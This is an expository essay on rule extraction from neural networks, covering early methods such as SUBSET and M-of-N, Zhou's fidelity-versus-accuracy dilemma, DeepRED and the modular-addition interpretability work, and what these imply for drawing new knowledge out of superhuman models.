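# Rule extraction from neural networks and what it implies for getting knowledge out of superhuman models

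## What rule extraction is and what it was for

Rule extraction produces a readable description of what a trained neural network computes. The description may be a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down the reasons for the network's answers, so rule extraction tries to recover them. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers and dates the first method to 1988. Many more methods appeared in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a revival in recent years.

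Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. It is easy to meet either requirement alone. A printout of every number in the network describes it perfectly, but nobody can use it. A description such as "the answer is usually no" is easy to understand and may even be right most of the time.

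### A network small enough to read

A network consists of units, each of which holds one number, its activation. Units pass their activations along connections, and each connection multiplies the activation by a number called its weight. The receiving unit adds up these products, adds a constant called its bias, and turns the total into its own activation.

In Craven's smallest example, five input units stand for five yes-or-no facts, $x_1$ to $x_5$, with an activation of 1 for true and 0 for false. They feed a single output unit through weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the output unit has a bias of −9. Its activation is 1 when

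$$6x_1 + 4x_2 + 4x_3 + 0x_4 - 4x_5 - 9 > 0$$

and 0 otherwise. (Other writers subtract the bias instead of adding it. The same unit then has a threshold of 9, which the weighted sum must exceed.)

Those six numbers are everything the network has learned, and they are surprisingly bad at conveying it. Take the question of whether $x_1$ has to be true. It does, but no single number shows this. The reader has to notice that the other positive weights add up to 8, which falls short of 9. Three rules make it plain:

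- if $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true, the output is 1;
- if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the output is 1;
- if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are true and $x_5$ is false, the output is 1.

When the middle rule's conditions are met, the total is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The rule doesn't mention $x_3$ or $x_4$, but $x_3$ can only raise the total and $x_4$ doesn't affect it, so the rule holds whatever their values. The rule needs all its conditions. Without the one on $x_5$, for example, the total can fall to −3. Together, the three rules cover exactly the 8 of 32 possible inputs that give an output of 1. They can also be written as a single, shorter rule: $x_1$ must be true, along with at least two of "$x_2$", "$x_3$" and "not $x_5$". The two wordings agree in every case, so the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

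Larger networks put layers of hidden units between input and output, and usually replace the sharp on-off step with a smooth curve such as the logistic function, $a = 1/(1+e^{-\text{net}})$, where "net" is the total that reaches the unit. Craven gives several reasons why such networks are hard to interpret. A typical network of his day had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. The effect of one input can depend on the values of others, so nobody can work it out in isolation. A hidden unit also may not match any familiar concept, because a single concept may be spread over many units that are each involved in many other concepts.

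### How extraction began

The first extraction methods came out of work on expert systems, programs that store specialist knowledge, usually as if-then rules, and reason from it. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, described getting the rules from a human expert and then debugging them as the hardest and most expensive step, and added that for some problems no expert exists. His system, MACIE, replaced the rules with a network trained on examples.

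He tried it on an imaginary factory that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons, with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses. He suggested that a hand-written rule for hydrogen faults would begin "If one (or both??) hydrogen readings indicate a problem", and would still ignore the other gauges that a hydrogen fault affects. The network took about a minute to train and correctly diagnosed roughly 810 of every 1,000 noisy test cases, compared with 513 for always giving the most common diagnosis.

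Gallant printed the whole network as a small table of integers, with one row for each diagnosis. The row for "system functions correctly" is 7, −3, −3, −3, 1, −3, −7, −7, −1, where the first number is the bias and the rest are weights on the gauges. The only positive weight is on the gauge for the lemon squeezer's power supply, so a fault reading on that gauge slightly raises the total for this diagnosis. The network outputs the diagnosis with the highest total, so only the differences between rows matter, and the weight can't be interpreted without the other eight rows.

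MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules even though its knowledge base contained none, which Gallant called amusing. A small calculation in his paper shows how such rules can be legitimate. In a network with three possible diagnoses, one reading is known and two are missing. Diagnosis G3 leads G2 by 7 points, and the missing readings can change that gap by at most 2, so G2 is ruled out whatever they are. The rule "If this reading is true, then not G2" isn't written anywhere in the network, but it is true of the network because it follows from the weights.

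*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to Gallant's routine, which reached a wide readership in 1988. That year Saito and Nakano published a medical diagnosis system that got its rules by experiment. As Craven describes it, their program proposed a rule, switched on only the inputs the rule required, and checked whether the network gave the diagnosis. It then also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be absent, and accepted the rule if the diagnosis disappeared.

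The number of candidate rules was a problem, because each yes-or-no feature can be required, forbidden or left out, so $n$ features allow $3^n$ rules. Saito and Nakano therefore limited how many conditions a rule could have, and tried only combinations that occurred in their training data. Craven points out that limiting the conditions could produce rules that the network does not obey. If the network gives a diagnosis only when three symptoms are absent, and the program allows just two such conditions, it may accept a rule with two. A reader could not detect the error from the rule's wording. A later method by Gallant avoided the problem by tracking the full range of values that the unmentioned inputs could produce, much as in the calculation about G2, and so accepted only valid rules.

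### Trust, transfer and discovery

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) began from the worry that neural networks might never realise their full potential without some way to explain their decisions. Part of the worry was trust. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program wants to know how it reaches its decisions, and a good score on past cases does not show this.

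People also wanted to transfer what a network had learned to other systems. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, noted that the results of training were difficult to transfer to another network and all but impossible to transfer directly to a different kind of program. Rules are easier to transfer. An engineer can also edit one rule without changing the others, turn a rule into a database query, or use the rules to correct an existing theory.

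Towell and Shavlik used rule extraction to correct a theory. They started with rules from the biological literature for recognising promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The rules were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters in the test collection. Towell and Shavlik built the rules into a network, trained it on examples, and extracted revised rules from it. The revised rules were about as accurate as the network and much easier to follow than its roughly 3,000 connections.

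The remaining aim was scientific discovery. A network may pick up a relationship in the data that nobody had recognised as important, and a readable version would let people examine it. Towell and Shavlik compared a trained network to Pierre de Fermat, the seventeenth-century mathematician who wrote that he had found a wonderful proof of his last theorem but left the proof out. Likewise, people can see that a network has found something but not what it found. The comparison is a good one, but historians mostly doubt that Fermat had a valid proof, whereas anyone can test a network on new cases to find out whether it has learned something.

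Rules can also be learned directly from data, but Craven argued that networks predict better on some problems and that extraction is worth doing on those. In Towell and Shavlik's tests on promoters, the extracted rules were clearly more accurate than those of C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. On splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts surplus stretches out of a gene's sequence, C4.5 did as well as both the network and the extracted rules, so using a network did not improve accuracy.

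### Kinds of method, and how to score them

By 1995 there were enough methods that Andrews and colleagues proposed a taxonomy to sort them. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) later described the taxonomy as a basis for systematic comparison. The taxonomy covers the form of the rules, how far a method looks inside the network, whether it needs a special network or special training, the quality of the rules, and how much computation it takes to extract them. Later surveys have mostly sorted methods by how far they look inside the network.

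A decompositional method describes individual units and then combines the descriptions. Craven gives an example with three hidden units. One switches on when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true, another when $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are true, and the third when $x_5$ is true. The output switches on when any hidden unit does. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output's rule gives a rule that uses only the inputs: $x_1$ and $x_2$, or $x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$, or $x_5$. This works neatly because every hidden unit is either on or off.

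A pedagogical method ignores the network's weights. It feeds the network cases and learns rules from the outputs, as Saito and Nakano's program did. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. Duch's *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* describes one of them, DEDEC, which uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance and then applies an ordinary rule-learning program to the inputs that matter.

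The taxonomy also gave the field four measures of quality: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the extracted description gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share in which it gives the correct answer. Zhou writes them as

$$\text{fidelity}_R = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq f_N(x)\}$$

$$\text{accuracy}_R = 1 - \text{Prob}\{x \in X \mid f_R(x) \neq h(x)\}$$

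where $X$ is the set of test cases, $f_R$ is the answer from the rules, $f_N$ is the answer from the network, and $h$ is the right answer.

A fidelity figure means little unless one knows what an empty description would score on the same cases. In the five-input network, if the last of its three rules is deleted, the remaining two differ from the network on 2 of the 32 inputs, for a fidelity of about 94%. But a description that always outputs 0 scores 75%, because the network outputs 0 on 24 of the 32 inputs. The rule "The output is 1 whenever $x_1$ is true" also scores 75%.

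Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answers. Suppose the right answer is 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true. The network is then right on 28 of the 32 inputs. The full set of three rules has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 87.5%, while the single rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" has a fidelity of 87.5% and an accuracy of 100%. Where a network is wrong, no description can match both the network and the truth, so anyone extracting rules has to decide which one the rules should describe.

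Rules extracted after separate training runs are consistent if they classify the same cases in the same way. Two rule sets can be perfectly consistent even if they give quite different explanations, because consistency depends only on their classifications.

Comprehensibility is the weakest of the four. Researchers usually measured it by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. Towell and Shavlik admitted that "understandable" was ill-defined, and they looked at what individual rules meant as well as counting them. Counting can at least identify the hopeless cases, such as the 322 rules with 1,582 conditions that an older method produced when they ran it on the promoter problem for comparison. Craven quotes a more demanding standard from the machine-learning researcher Ryszard Michalski, who proposed in 1983 that the results of machine learning should resemble, in both meaning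 and structure, what a human expert might produce from the same observations.

### Three things to want from a superhuman model

Michalski's standard is awkward to apply when the model is better than the expert. "Superhuman" here means better than the best people at a given task, so a chess program can be superhuman even if it can do nothing else. Someone who wants knowledge from such a model might want any of three things, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

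Some of the knowledge that can be extracted from a network is knowledge people already have. Extraction then serves to check that the model relies on sound reasons, and experts can compare the extracted rules with what they know. Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules were close to this case. They began as published biology, and the revised version could be rewritten in a form that biologists already used. The risk is that experts may believe a rule because it is familiar, when someone could have guessed the same rule without looking at the network.

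Another is knowledge that people lack, which was the point of the comparison with Fermat. Researchers have no known answer to compare an extracted claim with, so they have to test it directly against the world. The claim may also look nothing like what an expert would have written, so an extraction method that prefers familiar-looking rules could discard the knowledge that made the model worth studying.

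The last is latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds and uses but that does not appear in its output. Gallant's lemonade network output only a diagnosis, although its weights also reflected which faults disturb which gauges. Almost everything the classifiers of the 1990s had learned was latent, since they could output only a label. The output of a model that writes text can include some of the information it uses, along with information it does not use. Latent knowledge may be new or familiar to people. In either case, researchers have to show that the model uses it, which they cannot do by checking a textbook.

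The measures from 1995 are least reliable for knowledge that people lack. In the five-input network example, deleting the last rule leaves an extraction with two rules and a fidelity of 94%. If experts in the subject already knew those two rules, the extraction would contain everything they knew but omit the one rule that would have been new to them.

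## Deciding whether to explain the network or the world

Where a network is wrong, extracted rules can match either the network (fidelity) or the truth (accuracy). A method that Zhou and his colleagues published in 2003 gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy with some settings, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy with others, but they did not say which settings were preferable. The field's four standard measures gave no basis for choosing, because they included both fidelity and accuracy.

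### Zhou's dilemma

The argument needs only one new test case that the network gets wrong. Suppose someone can revise the rules to give any answer on that case. Giving the network's answer lowers the rules' accuracy, giving the right answer lowers their fidelity, and any other answer lowers both, so a better extraction method would not help.

When the network gets a case right, the rules match the network if and only if they match the truth. So the fidelity and accuracy of a set of rules can't differ by more than the network's error rate. If the network is wrong on 3% of cases, the gap is at most 3 percentage points.

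Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method for extracting a full list of rules that always agrees with the network. However, Zhou pointed out that several research groups had extracted rules that were more accurate than the networks they came from. Raising the fidelity of those rules to 100% would have made them less accurate.

Zhou concluded that the field had confused two goals. One, which he called rule extraction *using* neural networks, is to build a readable system that gives right answers, with the network serving only as a tool. Zhou considered this the main goal, since people usually choose a network because it predicts better than the alternatives. The rules don't need to resemble the network for this purpose, so he dropped fidelity as a criterion and kept accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility.

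The other goal, rule extraction *for* neural networks, is to understand how a trained network works. For this goal, Zhou dropped accuracy and kept the other three measures. He thought rules more accurate than the network were undesirable because they would not show how it works. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent*, calls this extra accuracy an actively bad result because it may hide the network's limitations.

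*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) still cites the distinction, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar one for methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes the distinction as a difference in attitude. An auditor is sceptical of the model and has correct answers or agreed standards to check it against, while a scientist trusts the model and wants to learn from it. The paper adds that a scientist should trust a model only after several rounds of auditing.

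Someone who wants new knowledge from a superhuman model needs both fidelity and accuracy, so this purpose doesn't fit neatly into either of Zhou's goals. A claim to have extracted new knowledge means both that the model contains it and that it is true. Zhou was right to keep the two measures separate, but his reasoning would make fidelity irrelevant here because the aim is to learn about the world. Yet accurate rules may not have come from the model, since someone could have taken them from a textbook.

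### What the 1993 rules did with the network's mistakes

Towell and Shavlik reported fidelity separately for the cases that the network got right and the cases that it got wrong. They compared two extraction methods. Theirs produced M-of-N rules, which apply when at least M of N listed conditions hold. The other, SUBSET, was the older method that had needed 322 rules for the promoter problem. These are their figures for agreement between rules and network on the training examples:

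| Problem and method | Overall | When the network was correct | When the network was incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The 99% looks like a misprint, because an overall figure can't be higher than both of the figures it combines. The SUBSET row implies that the networks were wrong on about 5% of the promoter examples, which would put overall agreement for the M-of-N rules at about 94%.

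On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 93% of the time overall but on fewer than a third of its mistakes. The overall figure barely reflects this because mistakes were rare. The three numbers in that row imply that the network was wrong on about 3% of the training examples, so overall agreement would have been about 92% if the rules had reproduced none of its mistakes and about 95% if they had reproduced all of them. Overall agreement can also rank methods wrongly. On both problems, the M-of-N rules had higher overall agreement than SUBSET, but SUBSET reproduced more of the network's mistakes.

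The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so when the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, the rules must be right. The M-of-N rules corrected about 90% of the network's mistakes this way. That makes them excellent for recognising promoters but close to useless for explaining why the network made those mistakes.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) splits agreement in the same way. The researchers trained strong language models on weaker models' answers, and wanted the strong models to avoid copying the weak models' mistakes. They measured agreement separately for the cases the weak model got right and the cases it got wrong, since a single figure would have mixed useful learning with copied errors.

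### Measuring fidelity on the disagreement set

The same arithmetic causes more trouble when the rare cases are the valuable ones. Suppose a chess engine and a panel of masters each choose a move in 10,000 positions and agree on 9,500. If a surrogate, a readable model meant to imitate the engine, always plays the masters' move, its fidelity to the engine is 95%. But it contains nothing from the engine that the masters didn't already know, and someone could have built it without running the engine.

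Suppose another surrogate matches the engine in 9,100 of the 9,500 undisputed positions and in 200 of the 500 disputed ones. Its overall fidelity is 93%, slightly lower than that of the surrogate that copies the masters. But it reproduces 40% of the engine's departures from the masters, while the surrogate that copies them reproduces none.

The 500 disputed positions are the disagreement set, the cases where a model's answer differs from that of the best human experts or the accepted theory. Anyone who claims to have extracted knowledge that people lack should measure fidelity on these cases, because on all others the experts' own answers would score just as well.

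Fidelity still matters on the cases where the model and the experts agree. In a task with only two possible answers, a surrogate that always contradicts the experts would score 100% on the disagreement set and 0% everywhere else. It would not help predict when the model departs from the experts, which is most of what we want to learn.

A related problem is that two models can agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that two independent models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of cases. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues controlled for this effect in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), a study of distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". They trained another student on an unrelated teacher. If both students agree with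 the original teacher equally often, the agreement shows only that they are good at the task.

A correction called error consistency, from *Beyond accuracy* (2020), subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}}$$

Here $p_{obs}$ is the share of cases in which both parties are right or both are wrong, and $p_{exp}$ is the share expected if they were independent but just as accurate. In the chess example, we can treat the masters' move as the right answer. The engine matches the masters 95% of the time and the surrogate that copies them matches 100% of the time, so $p_{obs}$ and $p_{exp}$ are both 0.95 and $\kappa$ is 0. If the other surrogate plays the masters' move in the 300 disputed positions where it misses the engine's, its $\kappa$ is about 0.33. One weakness of the correction, which Goel and colleagues identified, is that it counts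 two different wrong answers as agreement, so on the disagreement set the surrogate should count as agreeing only when it finds the engine's actual move.

Small disagreement sets give unreliable figures. A score of 40% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way on 500 positions, but more than 20 points on 20 positions. Error consistency has the same problem. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found that the 95% confidence interval for $\kappa$ can span about 0.2 even with 400 trials, and that many published differences between vision models were not statistically significant. For comparing models with people, they recommend a test on which the people are right half the time. The chess equivalent would be to test a surrogate on equal numbers of disputed and undisputed positions, where copying the masters would give a fidelity of only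 50%.

### Mistakes and discoveries

The lessons of the 1993 figures may not apply to superhuman models. The cases that the rules failed to reproduce were the network's errors, whereas people hope that a superhuman model's departures from experts are improvements. Perhaps extraction removes noise and keeps knowledge.

Towell and Shavlik thought that their rules sometimes beat the networks because extraction reduced overfitting, which is learning accidental features of the training examples. They had some evidence for this. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting on the promoter problem, the rules lost their advantage. On artificial problems with known solutions, the M-of-N rules almost always needed fewer examples than the network to get every case right, provided the network could learn the problem at all. The network's remaining errors came from weak connections that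 carried accidental correlations, and the extraction method removed those connections.

On the promoter data, the extracted M-of-N rules also kept nearly all of the network's correct departures from the theory of the day. The published rules recognised no promoters, so every promoter the trained network recognised was a departure from that theory. The M-of-N rules agreed with the network on 98% of the cases it got right, and about half of those cases were promoters. Even if all the disagreements fell on promoters, the M-of-N rules would still have kept about 96% of these departures.

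That is encouraging, but this knowledge was easy to keep. The published rules required every listed letter of the DNA sequence to match, and much of the improvement came from accepting imperfect matches, which a few compact rules could express. Towell and Shavlik attributed most differences between their rules and the network to the combined effect of many weak connections that the rules left out. Discarding those connections removes whatever they contribute, whether right or wrong. A similar method might find what makes a chess engine better than the masters if its advantage comes from a few strong patterns they have overlooked. But if the advantage comes from thousands of small adjustments, the method would probably discard them along with the noise, and overall fidelity would hardly change.

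An engine that regularly beats the masters must gain something by playing differently, so its disagreements with them can't all be noise. But some of the 500 disputed moves could be blunders, and in other positions both moves might be equally good. Experts also can't assume that the model makes mistakes where they would. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models on recognising objects from their silhouettes, and 34 were more accurate than the human observers. Only four of those 34 matched people's pattern of errors as closely as people match one another's.

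How closely fidelity and accuracy are linked also depends on the quality of the model. Stanton and colleagues trained image-recognition students on increasing amounts of data labelled by a teacher. When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, the students' fidelity rose and their accuracy fell, much as Zhou would have predicted. When the teacher was a more accurate combination of three networks, both rose, though accuracy rose only slightly. A superhuman model is more like the combined teacher, so copying it more closely should usually improve a surrogate's answers.

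The reverse inference, from a surrogate's good answers to its likeness to the model, is much weaker, because a student can improve without becoming more like its teacher. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that distillation made small language models better at mathematical problems, but the students' scores were not reliably related to how often they agreed with the teacher. Students that did well also did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps. A surrogate that gives good answers may therefore have learned little of what is distinctive about the model.

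### What can replace accuracy

The usual way of measuring accuracy, which treats the experts' answers as correct, fails on a disagreement set because it counts every discovery as an error. The engine scores 0% on the 500 disputed positions, and so does any surrogate that copies it perfectly.

Some tasks can be scored without anyone knowing the right answer. Bewley considers programs that take a series of actions, such as driving a car, for which there is no list of correct actions. He replaces accuracy with the total reward the program earns. In chess, the equivalent is to let the surrogate play games and count its wins.

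A good result would show that the surrogate plays well, but not that it plays like the engine, since very different styles can win equally often. Close imitation does not guarantee good results either. Bewley and his colleagues trained decision trees to imitate car-driving programs. The largest trees scored more than 99.9% on unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. One reason for such gaps is that small differences add up and carry the imitator into situations the original rarely meets.

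Most scientific questions have no such score. Freiesleben and colleagues propose estimating how far a conclusion drawn from a model might be from the truth. Their example is a network that predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades from information such as their age, their parents' education and their grade in Portuguese. They average its predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade to estimate how the two grades are related, and measure how much this estimate varies across retrained models and different samples of data. The estimate is fairly stable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, and very uncertain outside that range, where there are few students.

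This method can show that a conclusion is fragile, but a stable conclusion may still be wrong, because every retrained model could share the same bias. The method assumes that the training procedure gets the right answer on average, which the researchers admit nobody can test.

Asking other strong models has a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems. For most scientific claims, the closest thing to winning a game is making a prediction that differs from the experts' and that new observations confirm.

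## Reading rules from the network's units and weights

To read rules from a network's weights, a decompositional method has to work out which combinations of inputs switch each unit on. The obvious way is to search for them. Towell and Shavlik called such methods SUBSET algorithms, because they look for subsets of a unit's incoming connections whose weights add up to more than its bias. (Towell and Shavlik subtract the bias, so it acts as a threshold.)

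SUBSET starts with the positive weights and finds sets whose sum exceeds the bias. For each set, it then looks for negative weights large enough to cancel the surplus, and adds conditions to rule them out. In the five-input network described earlier, with weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of 9, the sets {$x_1$, $x_2$} and {$x_1$, $x_3$} each total 10, and {$x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$} totals 14. The −4 on $x_5$ can cancel the pairs' surplus of 1 but not the larger set's surplus of 5, so SUBSET adds the condition "$x_5$ is false" only to the pairs, which gives the network's three rules.

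This works for units with few connections, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added connection, so in practice researchers have to limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik limited how many sets their version could collect for each unit.

Even a complete search can return rules that obscure what a unit does. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, inputs B, C and D have equal positive weights and E has a negative weight of the same size. SUBSET returns four rules for this unit, which together are equivalent to "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E". They kept seeing this pattern in SUBSET's output, so they designed an algorithm to look for it directly.

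### The M-of-N algorithm

The idea behind the algorithm is that individual connections rarely matter by themselves. If several have nearly the same weight, they are interchangeable, and only the number of them that are active matters. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Group each unit's connections by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
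3. Remove groups that make no difference. Some can never affect whether the total exceeds the bias. To find others, set each group's contribution to zero on every training example, and remove the group if the unit never changes state.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the biases, since the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on. Steepen the activation curve at the same time, so that units behave more like switches.
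5. Write each unit as a rule that compares its bias with a weighted count of true conditions.
6. Where possible, rewrite the rule without the numbers.

Towell and Shavlik illustrated this with a unit that has seven incoming connections. The three from A, C and F have weights near 6, and the other four have weights near 1. Grouping the weights and averaging each group gives three weights of 6.1 and four of 1.1. Their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the unit's bias as 10.9.

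One large weight and all four small ones add up to 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is below the 10.9 needed to switch the unit on. Two large weights add up to 12.2, which is enough. The small weights never change whether the unit switches on, so step 3 removes them. Step 5 gives "the unit is on if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds 10.9", and step 6 shortens this to "2 of {A, C, F}".

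The same rule holds for any bias between 10.5 and 12.2. With a bias of 10, one large weight and four small ones would also switch the unit on. With a bias of 12.5, two large weights would switch it on only in combination with a small one. So whether a weak connection can be ignored depends on its own size, the bias and all the other weights.

Step 6 doesn't always remove the numbers. If a rule has two groups of conditions with different weights, the algorithm lists the combinations that exceed the bias. If that would take more than five rules, it keeps the weighted sum.

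### What the promoter rules looked like

The main test used 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. Each sequence had 57 letters, and four input units represented each letter, one for each of A, G, T and C. According to the published biological rules, a promoter needs the right letters in two regions, "minus 10" and "minus 35", and the right conformation, or twist, of the DNA. Towell and Shavlik built the network with a unit for each of these conditions.

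SUBSET extracted the 322 rules mentioned earlier. When Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all the sequences, they extracted nine M-of-N rules, fewer than the 14 published rules they started from. In tests on unseen sequences, SUBSET's rules were significantly less accurate than the M-of-N rules.

One of the nine rules identifies the minus-10 region if at least two of three listed letters are present and none of three other listed conditions holds. A biologist could check this rule, in which a T at one position counts towards a match and a C or G there prevents one.

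Five of the nine rules are harder to read because they are weighted sums. One multiplies four counts by 5.1, 3.1, −1.9 and −3.1 and compares the total with 10. Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, questioned whether rules like this were fully symbolic. Their own method compares a unit's weights with the ideal weights for various M-of-N rules and picks the closest match. For promoters, it produced a single rule that requires 5 of 13 listed letters. This rule was right on 87.6% of test sequences, compared with 94.2% for the network it came from. It is much easier to read than the nine rules, but its error rate is roughly double the network's.

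The extraction also produced a small scientific finding. The conformation rules were missing from the extracted rules, which suggested that letters outside the two main regions mattered less than stated in the published theory. EITHER, a program that revises rules without a neural network, also dropped the conformation rules. This makes the finding more likely to be true of the data, but it also means that a network wasn't needed to discover it.

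### The two assumptions

M-of-N extraction assumes that every unit in the network is nearly on or nearly off. It also assumes that training doesn't change what the units mean, so the unit built to represent "minus 10" still represents it afterwards.

The on-or-off assumption makes a unit's weights equivalent to a logical rule. Without it, the two can disagree. In the seven-connection example, the rule is "2 of {A, C, F}" and the bias is 10.9. If A and C have activations of 0.8 and everything else is off, the total is only 9.76, so the unit stays off when it should be on under the rule. If A, C and F are all at 0.4 and the four weak inputs are fully on, the total is 11.72, so the unit switches on even though A, C and F count as off under the rule. Towell and Shavlik could partly enforce the assumption by steepening the activation curve.

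The names in the extracted rules depend on the assumption about meaning. Without it, the rule "promoter if minus 10 and minus 35" becomes "output if unit 7 and unit 12", which doesn't tell a reader what the units represent. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that meanings were usually stable. They also recognized that if the original rules lack a concept the network needs, training may change an existing unit to represent it, leaving the unit with a misleading name. They warned that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions, and nearly all modern networks start that way.

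A network without built-in meanings can also use a distributed representation, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across several units. For example, two units that are each on or off can distinguish four DNA patterns, one for each combination. Neither unit represents any of the patterns by itself, so neither has a correct name, even though the network can tell the patterns apart perfectly.

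### DeepRED and deeper networks

One way around the naming problem is to eliminate the hidden units from the final rules. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) did this for networks with several hidden layers, while most earlier decompositional methods handled only one.

DeepRED works backwards from the output. It first fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", it fits another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds, and it continues in this way until it reaches the inputs. It then substitutes each set of rules into the next and deletes contradictions and repetitions. The method doesn't need names for the units. It also doesn't need them to be on or off, because a tree can split an activation at any value, and at several values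 if necessary.

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. The one with the most inputs used 784 pixels to classify whether a handwritten digit was a 1, but it had only 15 hidden units. DeepRED beat a pedagogical method on several of the networks, including one built by hand to compute the XOR of eight inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are on.

The XOR network shows that substitution can make a description much longer. Comparing the eight inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, detects an odd number of 1s in seven comparisons. But any complete list of if-then rules over the inputs needs 128 rules with eight conditions each, because changing any input changes the answer. DeepRED's substitution removes the intermediate results that make the shorter description possible.

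Substituting condition by condition also makes the running time exponential, as *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) judged DeepRED unsuitable for inputs as large as ordinary images, and avoided the substitution by fitting a small tree to each layer and using heatmaps to connect the trees to the input. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (2017), González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, from the DeepRED group, instead retrained the network to make its rules easier to extract. Retraining may be sensible for building a readable classifier, but the rules then describe a different network from the original.

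### Modular addition

Researchers have completely read a distributed representation in at least one small network. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that the network represents numbers as angles on a circle, as a clock does.

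The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. It combines the two numbers using standard identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. This score is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder. With a single value of $w$, neighbouring answers can have almost the same score, so the network adds up the scores for five values.

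The evidence was unusually good. Sums of these five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the scores with the cosine formula slightly improved the network's predictions, so the remaining 5% seems to have been mostly noise. Removing the five frequencies from the network's calculations ruined its performance.

No unit in the network stands for "the sum", and the weights look meaningless until someone describes them in terms of waves. Knowing the task and the relevant mathematics helped the researchers greatly. Nobody has that advantage with a superhuman model that knows something people don't.

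Later work showed that the description didn't apply to every network that had learned the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that fairly small changes in a network's design or training could lead to a different algorithm. In the "pizza" algorithm, the network adds the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The horizontal coordinate of the result is

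$$\cos(wa) + \cos(wb) = 2\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The last factor contains the required sum, but the factor before it depends on the difference between the numbers. This earlier factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, which makes the signal weak. A pizza network is therefore less confident about such pairs, but a clock network isn't. Some networks used both algorithms at once.

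Both kinds of network can get every answer right, so a perfect score doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. The difference doesn't matter to someone who wants only the addition rule, but finding out how a particular model solves the problem requires looking inside that model.

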